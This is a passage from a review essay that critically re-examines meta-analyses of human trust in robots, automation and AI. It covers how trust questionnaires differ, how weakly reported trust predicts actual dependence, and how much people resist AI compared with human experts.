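A more basic problem with most of these experiments is that many participants lose nothing if the robot fails, whereas Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, for example, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) showed people online videos of a robot playing a game and varied how well it played. Viewers could judge how skilled the robot was, but they did not have to rely on it.

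McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) tried to include vulnerability in the analysis in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They screened 5,309 abstracts from January 2011 to June 2020 and found 85 candidate articles, but only 21 reported enough information to include. They sorted the 36 effects from these articles by what made the user vulnerable. The table gives the average effect on trust in each category after they removed four outliers. The intervals are recalculated from the published standard errors.

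| Source of vulnerability | How studies created it | Effects | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot of uncertain competence | sharing control of a drone or simulated car; playing a card-matching game | 12 | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| Giving a robot sensitive information | discussing one's drinking; stating restaurant preferences | 7 | 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| Risking money | investment games; a card game | 10 | 0.26 | −0.01 to 0.53 |
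| Being near a large, heavy robot | travelling to a destination together; sorting recycling | 3 | 0.13 | −0.44 to 0.70 |

The paper reports 15 effects for the first category, but by its own list there are 12. Two of the researchers assigned the categories and settled disagreements by discussion. They acknowledge that raters unaware of the study's purpose would have been better.

Across all 36 effects, the pooled g is 0.36 (0.13 to 0.59), with an I² of 70 percent and a prediction interval of −0.74 to 1.45. Without the four outliers, g is 0.33 (0.19 to 0.46), I² falls to 32 percent and the prediction interval narrows to −0.12 to 0.78. Some of that improvement is automatic, since removing the most extreme results makes any set of studies look more consistent. Removing the outliers also raises the simple average for large robots from −0.27 to 0.07, because two of the four were negative effects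 in that category.

The pooled effect shows that researchers' attempts to raise trust tended to work, but, like the 2011 average for all factors, it can't be used to estimate the effect of any particular attempt.

McKenna and colleagues conclude that trust is most likely to grow where users are unsure of a robot's competence, and they advise designers to concentrate on performance there. Their own test does not support this ranking, because the four categories did not differ significantly (p = .53). A second model, without an intercept, gave a significant result, but it tests only whether the category averages differ from zero. Only the first category's average clearly does. Treating this as a difference between categories is the mistake, described earlier, of comparing significance instead of effects.

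Another weakness of the advice about performance is that most experiments in the first category varied the robot's voice, gaze or conversation, or what participants knew, but did not vary the robot's competence. The clearest exception compared robots with and without a learning algorithm, but McKenna and colleagues removed its effect size (g = 3.03) as an outlier.

More importantly, none of the listed comparisons is between a high-stakes and a low-stakes version of the same task. The analysis can test whether, for example, a friendlier voice has more effect when money is involved, but it can't show whether having something to lose makes people trust a robot more or less. Two of the experiments varied the robot's vulnerability instead of the user's. People trusted a robot more when it made vulnerable remarks, with effects of 0.64 and 0.81.

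### How real the risks were

The categories also combine studies in which participants had very different amounts to lose. Telling a computerised therapist about one's drinking means disclosing something sensitive, whereas few people mind revealing which restaurants they like. Nobody was in danger in the simulated emergency evacuation. In one of the more realistic studies, a robot at a student dormitory asked people to let it through a door into or out of a restricted area. Agreeing might have compromised the building's security. Whether the robot was carrying food made little difference to people's decisions (g = −0.16).

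Physical risk is the hardest to study. McKenna and colleagues explain that experiments with heavy robots need extra staff and safety procedures, such as an emergency stop or an operator ready to take over, which may lead researchers to choose safer designs. These necessary precautions also remove much of the danger that would make participants vulnerable, and participants who know about them may be trusting the experimenter more than the robot.

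Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People with nothing to lose might trust a robot for its pleasant manner because they have no reason to check its work, or they might ignore its manner because they don't care how the task turns out. To find out which, researchers would need to give people the same robot and the same task with different amounts at stake. They can't tell from Xu and colleagues' average for human likeness, because it excludes five articles that measured trust through behaviour, such as how people allocated resources, and such tasks can give participants something to lose.

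*The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that came closer to involving a physical risk. Participants passed an automated vehicle in a narrow corridor and had to watch its path to avoid a collision. They reported more trust in the vehicle when a human-like robot sat on top and appeared to drive. The robot was not driving, so its presence was no reason to think the vehicle safer.

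## Reported trust and actual use

Most of the pooled results so far concern trust that people reported on questionnaires. Designers and employers usually care more about whether people switch a machine on, follow its advice and check its work. How far the results apply to this behaviour depends on what the questionnaires measure and whether people who report more trust also use machines more.

### What the questionnaires measure

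Razin and Feigh (2023; journal version 2024), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments on trust in robots, computers and automation up to June 2021 and found 62 questionnaires. In a third of the experiments, the researchers wrote their own, often borrowing questions from others. Another 12.6 percent used a single question and 12.0 percent used two. The most common questionnaire, a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, appeared in 21.7 percent of the experiments. Bonnie Muir's older scale came second with 8.0 percent.

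About half of the 62 questionnaires have little published evidence of their quality. Razin and Feigh found no tests of quality for 24 percent of them, and only Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a scale's items, for another 24 percent. A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure trust, because ten nearly identical questions about whether a robot is likeable would also produce a high alpha.

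Research on AI has similar problems. Scharowski et al. (2025) point out that studies often use single questions or home-made questionnaires, which makes their results hard to compare. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, left out single-question studies and still found many different definitions and scales in the remaining 45 articles.

Razin and Feigh argue that trust questionnaires have more in common than their labels suggest. They compared 25 questionnaires that measure several dimensions of trust and have some evidence of quality, and sorted those dimensions into ten groups.

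| Dimension | What it covers | Questionnaires (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Faith in technology | attitude to machines in general | 10 |
| Familiarity | experience with the product, or its reputation | 6 |
| Situation normality | similarity to systems the person already knows | 6 |
| Emotional response | liking, comfort, attachment | 11 |
| Shared mental model | a sense that person and machine understand the task in the same way | 12 |
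| Structural trust | belief that the machine will keep to laws and norms | 9 |
| Capability-based trust | belief that the machine can do the task reliably | 19 |
| Affective trust | belief that the machine will support the person's goals | 15 |
| General trust | direct questions about trust | 14 |
| Intention to use | willingness to use the machine | 12 |

Capability is the most common dimension, but a quarter of these questionnaires don't have it, so meta-analysts who pool them are combining different things.

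The same word can also mean different things. In one questionnaire, "faith" is a belief in technology generally, which a person may hold without evidence. In another, it is close to overall trust in one program, and in Muir's, it concerns how robust a machine will be in future. "Reliance" can mean that the machine works reliably, that it keeps to accepted rules, or that the person intends to use it, while Lee and See use the word for behaviour.

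Razin and Feigh use one dimension, which they call a shared mental model, to cover what others call understanding, responsiveness, transparency and ease of use. This grouping is broad, since drivers can find a navigation system easy to use without knowing how it chooses a route. Some of the agreement between questionnaires may therefore come from the breadth of the ten groups.

### Two scales side by side

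Two measures of "trust" can differ considerably, as do the Jian scale and a scale by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of software that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries, used both.

| | Jian scale | Merritt scale |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | one particular system | machines in general |
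| Number of items | 12 | 6 |
| A favourable item | "I am confident in the system" | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" |
| An unfavourable item | "The system is deceptive" | "For the most part I distrust machines" |

Someone who is wary of machines in general but has used one good machine for years could score low on the Merritt scale and high on the Jian scale. In an experiment, making a machine more accurate should raise scores on the Jian scale but hardly change people's view of machines in general. An analyst who counted both scores as trust in the machine would therefore underestimate the average effect of accuracy. Razin and Feigh avoid this by treating faith in technology as an antecedent of trust.

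The Jian scale has a different weakness, which is that two of its 12 items, "The system is reliable" and "The system is dependable", are themselves ratings of reliability. When researchers ask people how reliable a machine is and correlate the answers with Jian scores, they are partly correlating a rating with itself. Even if the 12 items were uncorrelated with one another, each would correlate about .29 with the total (1/√12, if answers to every item vary equally). This overlap may explain some of the correlation between performance and trust in the meta-analyses of automation and AI. The item "I am familiar with the system" creates the same problem for studies of familiarity.

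Jian's team built the scale from words instead of a theory. They asked 30 students to judge how closely words about trust were related, separately for trust between people and trust in machines, and then grouped the words. The final items come from the groups for trust between people. "Integrity" was grouped with "honour" for people but not for machines, so the students may have taken a machine's integrity to mean that it was sound rather than moral. The team also dropped words such as "competence" and "predictable", whose emotional tone was neutral or mixed.

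Razin and Feigh conclude that the scale mostly measures beliefs about a machine's intentions and honesty. They are surprised that its scores correlate well with scores on capability scales. But most people who call a machine "reliable" or "dependable" probably mean that it works well, which would explain the correlation.

The choice of trust scale can change the result of an experiment. In four flight-simulator experiments, 129 students filled in both the Jian scale and a scale that follows Lee and See's theory of trust. Their scores on the two were only weakly related, mainly because of the Jian scale's items on distrust. In one experiment, a heavier workload lowered trust scores on the second scale but not on the Jian scale. A meta-analyst would therefore record an effect of workload on trust only if the researchers had used the second scale.

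### From trust to intention

Razin and Feigh also pooled results from 15 studies that had estimated how the dimensions relate to one another. They used partial correlations, which measure the link between two ratings after allowing for the other ratings in the same analysis. General trust had an average partial correlation of .47 with capability-based trust, .40 with structural trust and .37 with affective trust. They infer that measuring only capability may be a mistake. The intervals around the three averages overlap a good deal, so these figures don't show which of the three matters most.

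The average correlation between general trust and intention to use is .55 across seven studies, or .63 after an adjustment for missing studies. The unadjusted figure is safer, because correcting for publication bias normally lowers an average correlation, and this adjustment raised it. The published interval around .63 (.60 to .66) also doesn't account for differences between studies. Including them gives an interval of roughly .43 to .67 around the unadjusted average.

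People who report more trust in a machine also tend to report that they intend to use it. Taking both ratings from the same person may inflate this link. The link between reported trust and observed behaviour is much weaker.

### Trust and dependence

Researchers often treat how much people use a machine as a measure of how much they trust it. To find out how far apart the two are, Patton reviews experiments that measured both in a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023).

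Patton divides dependence on machines that give alerts into two kinds. Compliance is agreeing with the machine when it signals that something is there, and reliance is agreeing when it signals that nothing is. People who leave a building when the fire alarm sounds comply with it, while those who keep working because it is silent rely on it. Frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed events mainly reduce reliance.

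Patton's meta-analysis included only experiments in which researchers asked people about their trust in a machine and recorded how often they depended on it, by switching it on or agreeing with it. The average correlation between trust and dependence was .15, with individual correlations from −.23 to .71. At that average, trust and dependence share about 2 percent of their variation. If both follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also be above average in dependence, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

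Patton lists every correlation and its sample size, so the average can be recalculated. The next table does this for each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Correlations | Range | Simple average | Weighted by sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10 | −.22 to .45 | .13 | .16 |
| Reliance | 9 | .11 to .47 | .21 | .20 |
| Other use | 6 | −.23 to .71 | .07 | .04 |
| All | 25 | −.23 to .71 | .15 | .17 |

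The dissertation describes .15 as a weighted average, but it matches the unweighted average. Weighting by sample size gives .17. One paper, by Chien and colleagues, accounts for about half of the total sample (1,080 of 2,132), and without it the weighted average falls to .10.

However, many of the 2,132 are probably the same people counted more than once. Chien and colleagues contribute two correlations for 360 people and three for groups of 120, which also total 360. A paper by Huegli and colleagues contributes four correlations for 98 people and two for 58, which average close to zero. If entries like these do describe the same people, and each is counted once, the weighted average is about .20 with Chien and colleagues' data and .18 without it. Most of the fall to .10 therefore seems to come from counting the people in Huegli and colleagues' paper several times.

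Averaging the correlations within each of the ten papers and then weighting the papers equally gives .22, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about .07 to .38. The correlation is small by every method, but the estimate of .15 is imprecise, and the true average could well be somewhat higher.

The highest and lowest correlations are imprecise because they come from small samples. The highest, .71, comes from six people and has a confidence interval from −.24 to .97. The lowest, −.23, comes from 18 people and has an interval from −.63 to .27. A true correlation of .20 would be compatible with both.

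The results are more consistent for reliance, where all nine correlations with trust are positive. For compliance, the weighted average correlation is −.01 when Chien and colleagues' results are excluded. Selective reporting may explain part of this contrast. Wiczorek and Meyer found a correlation of .31 between trust and reliance but did not report the figure for compliance because it was not statistically significant. Patton notes that this omission may have skewed the average.

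### Why the link is weak

One reason is that most questionnaires produce a single trust score, although people can depend on a machine in more than one way. Suppose a fire alarm never misses a fire but often goes off when someone makes toast. People have good reason to rely on its silence but little reason to comply when it sounds, and a single rating of trust can't predict both. Patton describes an experiment by Chien and colleagues in which trust and compliance were higher when the workload was heavier, but reliance was highest when it was light.

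The relation between trust and use may also have a threshold. Razin and Feigh describe an air-traffic control project in which operators saw trusting a system as a yes-or-no decision. They needed a certain level of confidence before they would trust it, and most could say where that level was. If everyone in an experiment is already above their threshold, or everyone is below it, differences in trust will have little effect on use.

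Self-confidence may also matter, although the earlier experiments on automation gave mixed results. Patton ran three experiments in which participants could choose whether to use an automated aid. In the first, which simulated managing a warehouse, people used the aid more if they trusted it more and were less confident in themselves. The difference between trust and self-confidence was also related to use in the second experiment, in which participants had to detect hostile ships.

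Task difficulty had a less consistent effect. Making the warehouse task harder did not change how much people used the aid, but it did not lower their self-confidence either. In the ship task, use differed only between the easiest and hardest of four levels. In the third experiment, use depended on how heavy the workload felt. Someone with moderate trust may therefore use an aid when a task seems hard but ignore it when the task seems easy.

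Correcting for unreliable measurement would make little difference. If the ratings of trust and the records of behaviour each had a reliability of .80, the correlation would rise from .15 to .19, and trust and dependence would still share less than 4 percent of their variance.

These results limit what designers can conclude about dependence from a pooled effect on trust. If a feature raises reported trust by half a standard deviation, and the .15 measures how much trust changes dependence, the feature would raise dependence by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect could be larger or smaller, but these experiments give designers no reason to expect dependence to rise by half a standard deviation.

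The difference between trust and dependence also matters for the meta-analyses. For example, Stower and colleagues' average for competency trust combines ratings of a robot's helpfulness with measures of whether people followed its instructions, which is dependence. The average may not describe either of them well.

### Trust and monitoring

People can also show how much they trust a machine by how often they check on it. Researchers can record this from moment to moment with an eye tracker, without interrupting anyone to ask questions.

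Patton separately averaged the four correlations between trust and monitoring and got −.14, meaning that people who trusted the machine more checked it slightly less. The exception was a 2012 experiment by Pak and colleagues, in which participants with more trust asked more often for additional information before accepting or rejecting the machine's advice (r = .35). Patton argues that this is a different behaviour, because clicking to reveal information and then interpreting it takes much more effort than a glance. Without this experiment, the average is −.31, which means that trust and monitoring share nearly 10 percent of their variation.

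The argument for leaving it out is reasonable, but the −.31 then comes from only two papers with 41 people in total, and two of the three correlations come from the same 35 drivers. Counting each person once gives about −.28, with an interval of roughly −.54 to .03, so the link between trust and monitoring could be absent or much stronger than the one between trust and dependence. This is too little evidence for Patton's suggestion that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

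A pooled analysis from NASA's Langley Research Center and Old Dominion University adds some support. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments in which an automated system helped people with a monitoring task. They separated three grounds for trust that come from Lee and See's theory:

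- Performance: what the system does, and how well.
- Process: how it works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- Purpose: why its designers made it, and whether people are using it for that.

Sato and colleagues found that people who reported more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often, but they did not find this for trust based on process or purpose. This makes sense, because people who believe a system works well have less reason to check it, while believing that its designers meant well gives them little reason to stop checking. But three experiments have little statistical power to show that the three correlations really differ.

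If the pattern is real, questionnaires that mix several reasons for trust will understate the link between trust and monitoring, because monitoring would be related mainly to the items about performance.

People also look away from machines for reasons unrelated to trust, such as having too much else to do. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which a heavier workload reduced both trust and the time people spent looking at the automated task. In an experiment by Zhang and Yang, a heavier workload reduced looking time but did not change trust. A researcher who took less looking as a sign of more trust would have wrongly concluded that trust rose in both experiments.

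### When the machine becomes more reliable

The weak correlations compare one person with another, but designers often want to know whether improving a machine will increase both people's trust in it and their use of it. The evidence on that question is more favourable. Patton found that trust and dependence consistently rose and fell together in experiments that varied a machine's reliability. In one of these experiments, Bowden and colleagues changed only how reliable people thought the machine was, and trust and dependence still moved in the same direction.

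*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. "Twice as fast" is best read as a rough description, because the comparison depends on the scales. Trust is a rating, while dependence is usually a percentage of decisions. One point on a seven-point scale is a sixth of its range, but if people never use the ends of the scale, it is a larger share of the range they do use.

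In Ross's experiment on automated aids, an aid's accuracy was more closely correlated with agreement than with trust. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the previous result, because a correlation doesn't measure how much one thing changes when another does. Trust ratings could rise steeply with accuracy on average but correlate weakly with it if they varied widely between people who used the same aid. Some of the agreement was also automatic.

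If dependence lags behind trust, people may come to trust an improved machine but still underuse it. Patton cites several experiments in which people with an automated aid were less accurate than the aid would have been alone, because they rejected some of its correct advice. Asking them whether they trusted the aid might not have revealed the problem.

Trust and dependence can both rise with an aid's reliability even if they are unrelated across people. In an invented example, four people each use two aids, one that is right 60 percent of the time and one that is right 90 percent. Trust is a rating from 0 to 100, and agreement is the percentage of the aid's recommendations that the person accepts.

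| Person | Trust, 60% aid | Trust, 90% aid | Agreement, 60% aid | Agreement, 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 70 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

With the better aid, everyone's trust rises by 20 points and their agreement by 10. But for each aid, the correlation between trust and agreement across the four people is zero. Person D reports the most trust but accepts less advice than person A, who reports the least. The four may interpret the rating scale differently or have different levels of confidence in their own judgement. Because of these differences, the correlation does not show the effect of reliability, which is the same for everyone.

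Combining all eight pairs of numbers in one analysis would give a correlation of .27. So whether people used machines of different quality partly determines the size of the correlation between trust and dependence. In many experiments everyone uses the same machine, so the largest common cause of trust and dependence, the machine's quality, doesn't vary.

Research on trust between people has found a similar pattern. *Measures of interpersonal trust*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that many studies find no correlation between how much individuals say they trust others in surveys and how they behave in experiments. Other studies find a modest correlation when both measures are averaged by country. Averaging smooths out many of the differences between individuals, as it does in the invented example when the two columns are compared for each aid.

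### Does trust carry the effect of reliability?

Researchers who think trust matters for use can reasonably answer the weak correlation by arguing that trust is a mediator, meaning a step through which a cause has its effect. In their view, people trust a machine more when it is more reliable, and the extra trust leads them to use it more. Patton cites three studies that support this.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 88 people carried out a flight task while a second system gave them signals. Each person used a system that was right 90 percent of the time and one that was right 60 percent of the time. For some people the errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance. The analysis also indicated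 that trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance.

This is better evidence than a simple correlation because the researchers controlled the machine's errors. But they did not control trust, so the second step, from trust to compliance, is still a correlation. People who notice more of the false alarms might report less trust and also ignore more alerts, even if trust has no influence on their behavior. The statistical analysis would give much the same results in either case.

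Bowden and colleagues' experiment does not settle the question either, because a person who believes that a machine is accurate has a direct reason to follow its advice, whether or not that belief also makes them trust it. A stronger test would change people's trust without changing how accurate the machine is or how accurate they think it is. If people then followed the machine's advice more often, trust would be the likely reason. A friendlier voice might change trust in this way, although it could also make the machine seem more competent.

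Chancey and colleagues also propose that trust can act as a mediator only if the person has a clear choice and risks something by depending on the machine. Someone who has no alternative will use a machine regardless of trust, and someone with nothing to lose can follow its advice without trusting it. If they are right, low-stakes experiments will show a weaker link between trust and dependence than exists in a cockpit or a hospital, where operators can overrule a machine and face consequences for a wrong decision.

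## Acceptance of and resistance to AI: two large meta-analyses from 2025

Unlike most trust researchers, marketing researchers usually ask whether people will accept something from an AI system that a person could provide instead, such as a diagnosis, investment advice or a film recommendation. Two teams pooled experiments on this question in 2025, and both found that people respond slightly less favourably to the AI than to the person.

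*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) examines acceptance, which includes both favourable attitudes to an AI system as a substitute for a person and decisions to use one. Acceptance overlaps with trust because it also includes beliefs about the system's reliability and how comfortable people feel relying on it. But a patient may trust a program's diagnosis and still prefer to see a doctor.

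Most of the trust experiments described so far compare two versions of a machine, whereas each effect here (d) is the average response to an AI minus the average response to a person, in standard deviations. A negative d therefore shows that people prefer a person, but they may still trust the AI. For example, if they rate a doctor 6.5 out of 7 and a program 6.0, d is negative even though they think highly of both.

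### Which features go with acceptance

Li and colleagues started with 2,488 articles. They kept only experiments and quasi-experiments that compared responses to AI with responses to people and were published in journals or conferences in the top half of their field by impact factor. This left 287 effects from 136 studies in 61 publications, with 119,358 participants. The average d is −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08), which means that if one randomly chosen person rated the AI and another rated the human, the AI would get the better rating about 46 percent of the time. The results vary widely, and a quarter of the effects favour AI by 0.26 or more.

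Li and colleagues tested whether eight characteristics of the AI explained the variation, splitting one of them, transparency, in two. Each estimate in the table is the difference in d between effects with and without the characteristic, after allowing for 21 other variables. A positive number means more acceptance of AI. The intervals are recalculated from the published standard errors.

| Characteristic | Effects with it | Tested alone | Full model | 95% interval |
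|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: people see the AI as better than humans at the task | 21 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Reliability: low error | 78 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.22 to 0.07 |
| Input transparency: people know what data it uses | 76 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
| Process transparency: people know how it works | 7 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.62 to 0.11 |
| Anthropomorphism: human-like looks or language | 18 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
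| Expertise: general instead of specialised | 37 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| Role: acts instead of advising | 153 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.46 to −0.21 |
| Human involvement: high | 44 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.23 |
| Cost: people have to pay | 8 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.73 |

Capability has the largest estimate, large enough to turn the average reluctance into a preference for AI. The result for reliability probably doesn't contradict the trust research, though it seems to, because Li and colleagues define reliability as consistency and the full model already controls for capability. They also put 209 effects in the category "Not reliable/high error". Few experimenters would describe an AI as error-prone, so this category probably includes many studies that didn't mention errors.

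The evidence on transparency is too weak to support Li and colleagues' recommendation that policymakers prioritize rules on disclosing data sources over rules on explaining algorithms. The interval for input transparency just includes zero, and the estimate for process transparency is based on only seven effects.

The negative estimate for anthropomorphism is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding that human likeness raises trust a little. The trust experiments mostly compared more and less human-like machines directly. Li and colleagues compare results across different experiments, so the human-like systems may have been doing jobs for which people prefer a person anyway. The estimate is also much smaller, and not statistically significant, when anthropomorphism is the only characteristic in the model.

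That sensitivity is a problem for the whole table. The full model has 22 variables but only 61 publications, fewer than three for each variable. The estimate for cost depends on a few observations, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The result for an AI's role is the most reliable, because it is significant in both versions and the effects are split about evenly between the two sides of the comparison.

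Li and colleagues also looked for conditions that strengthen these effects. Capability, input transparency, anthropomorphism, role and cost all made more difference when consumers used AI for themselves than when professionals used it at work, while broad expertise mattered more to professionals. They speculate that the effects are stronger among consumers because consumer uses involve more personal data. Some effects may also look weaker among professionals only because there is less evidence (117 effects, against 170 for consumers). They identify no setting in which reliability matters more.

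Acceptance also varied by task, and was lower for tasks that involved moral judgement (−0.20) or sensitive personal data (−0.23). Age and gender made no detectable difference.

One set of figures in the paper is easy to misread. For example, Li and colleagues write that people are 9.36 percent more likely to accept an AI that advises than one that acts. A random response to the advisory AI has a 59.36 percent chance of being more favourable than a random response to the other, and this chance would be 50 percent if there were no difference. The 9.36 figure is the gap between those two numbers, and it doesn't measure how many more customers a company would gain.

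### Where resistance is strongest

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, pooled 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21 (−0.29 to −0.14). The two teams probably used many of the same experiments, so their agreement on a small negative average is not independent confirmation.

*Descriptive Statistics*, the detailed statistical output that Zehnle and colleagues published online, gives a prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would favour the AI in about one setting in three.

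| | Effects | Average d | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of AI** | | | |
| Systems | 102 | −0.17 | −0.31 to −0.03 |
| Assistants | 98 | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.04 |
| Algorithms | 215 | −0.24 | −0.36 to −0.12 |
| Robots | 13 | −0.83 | −1.18 to −0.48 |
| **Field of use** | | | |
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 | −0.24 to 0.00 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | 81 | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.06 |
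| Health care | 55 | −0.19 | −0.39 to 0.01 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 | −0.48 to −0.04 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.30 |
| Law and public safety | 28 | −0.45 | −0.70 to −0.20 |
| Transport | 7 | −0.80 | −1.51 to −0.09 |

People resisted robots much more than other kinds of AI, though only 13 effects concern robots. Resistance hardly differed among the other three types. On average, people resisted assistants no less than algorithms, although a summary from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, says that people trust AI when it feels like a helpful assistant.

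Resistance to AI was significantly higher in law and social welfare than in operations and management. Esade plausibly attributes such differences to high stakes, but when Zehnle and colleagues compared high-stakes with low-stakes tasks directly, the difference was small and not significant (−0.28 for high stakes, −0.17 for low).

Zehnle and colleagues' results agree with those of Li and colleagues on two points. Resistance was stronger to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), and stronger to AI that performed worse than people (−0.53) than to AI that performed better (−0.11). The two analyses found opposite results for anthropomorphism. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less resistance to human-like AI (−0.07 versus −0.23), although the difference could easily be due to chance.

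The average also varied with the kind of response, from −0.31 for feelings to −0.22 for behaviour and −0.11 for judgements of qualities such as competence. These judgements are the closest of the three to trust based on performance, so people seem to think an AI is nearly as competent as a person but are less keen to use it.

### Is resistance an artefact?

The abstract of *Not all AI is created equal* describes resistance to AI as "often an artifact of how researchers study it". The paper argues that effects shrink as studies become more like real life.

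Comparisons of single features provide only weak evidence that resistance is an artefact of unrealistic studies. Resistance was slightly weaker when participants had a financial reason to choose well (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers recorded behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23). But it was slightly stronger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21) and when the material was richer than plain text (−0.26 against −0.20). None of the four differences is statistically significant. Several lifelike features together might still reduce resistance, even if no single one clearly does.

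Two other choices by researchers did make a significant difference. One was whether the same participants responded to both the AI and the person, in which case resistance was −0.38, or each participant saw only one, in which case it was −0.19. Which design is more realistic depends on the situation. A patient offered a choice between a doctor and a program can compare the two, while a customer whose bank answers every query with a chatbot sees only the AI. Li and colleagues found no difference between the designs.

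Which human the AI is compared with matters more for interpreting the average. The effect was d = −0.27 when that person was an expert and d = 0.01 when they were not. Experts were the comparison in 81 percent of the effects, so much of what these papers call resistance to AI may be a preference for experts, which is often reasonable. The average is weak evidence about people whose alternative to AI is a friend's opinion or no advice.

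### Change over time

Zehnle and colleagues divided their effects by period. The last period runs to 2025 in their labels, but the latest articles date from 2023.

| Period | Effects | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
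| 2020 onwards | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Judgements improved steadily until people rated AI and humans about equally. The overall average changed little before 2020 and then moved much closer to zero. Esade says resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. These figures can't show that, because they combine all years from 2020 onwards, and many of the experiments published by 2023 probably took place before ChatGPT's release.

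Researchers' choices may also have changed. For example, if later experiments more often compared AI with non-experts, measured resistance would have fallen even if nobody's attitude had changed. Li and colleagues allowed for many such differences, though not that one, and still found that d rose by 0.020 a year. At that pace, an average gap of −0.15 would close in seven or eight years, but the published standard error is compatible with anything from about four years to more than sixty.

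A pooled average can therefore be out of date even when the analysts did everything correctly. The equally weighted average of the effects published before 2020 is about −0.42, twice the published pooled estimate of −0.21 and more than three times the estimate for 2020 onwards. The pooled estimate combines two periods that look quite different, so it describes neither well. Its confidence interval does not account for attitudes that are still changing.

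This matters less for the older meta-analyses of trust, because most of their estimates are correlations or differences between machines. If everyone's trust in machines rose by one point on a seven-point scale, the difference in trust between a reliable machine and an unreliable one would stay the same. The effect of a particular feature would change if experience altered how people respond to it. For instance, people who have used many chatbots might pay less attention to a friendly tone or notice errors sooner. Estimates of how much people trust AI, or of how AI compares with a human expert, therefore need replacing sooner than estimates of the effect of reliability.

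### Trust between usefulness and intention

Other meta-analysts have tried to work out how trust leads to acceptance. They pool surveys in which people rate how useful an AI system is, how much they trust it and whether they intend to use it, then fit a model in which perceived usefulness raises trust and trust raises intention to use. The indirect effect of usefulness on intention, through trust, is the product of these two effects.

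Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) presented a model of this kind, based on 40 studies, at the 2026 convention of the Association for Psychological Science. Their preprint, *The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports 36,403 participants. The path from perceived usefulness to trust is .75 and the path from trust to intention is .43, so the indirect effect of usefulness on intention through trust is .32. Performance expectancy has an indirect effect of .30 on intention through attitudes.

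The two routes may not be distinct, because perceived usefulness and performance expectancy are nearly the same belief, and the name often depends on which theory the survey's designers followed. The data are also sparse. Five variables form ten pairs, so 43 complete correlation tables would contain 430 correlations. The model uses 110, so most studies measured only some of its variables.

Other estimates of the indirect effect are smaller:

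- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, pooled 65 articles on AI assistants that can hold a conversation. Usefulness correlated .42 with trust, and trust .41 with intention. The product is only .17.
- Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 55 samples of health-care workers and students. The indirect effect of expected performance through trust was .10, while its direct effect on intention was .31. In this model trust carries about a quarter of the total.

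None of these models can show that usefulness comes before trust. A model in which trust raises both perceived usefulness and intention implies exactly the same three correlations as one in which usefulness raises trust and trust raises intention. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, a meta-analysis with more than 14,000 respondents, uses an order close to the reverse, with credibility leading to perceived usefulness. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), a single survey, trust was related to intention only indirectly, with no significant direct link.

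The outcome in these models is also what people say they intend to do. Reported trust is only weakly related to actual use, so a strong path from trust to intention may be a poor guide to how much people go on to use an AI system.

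## Which factors matter most, and whether the type of machine changes the answer

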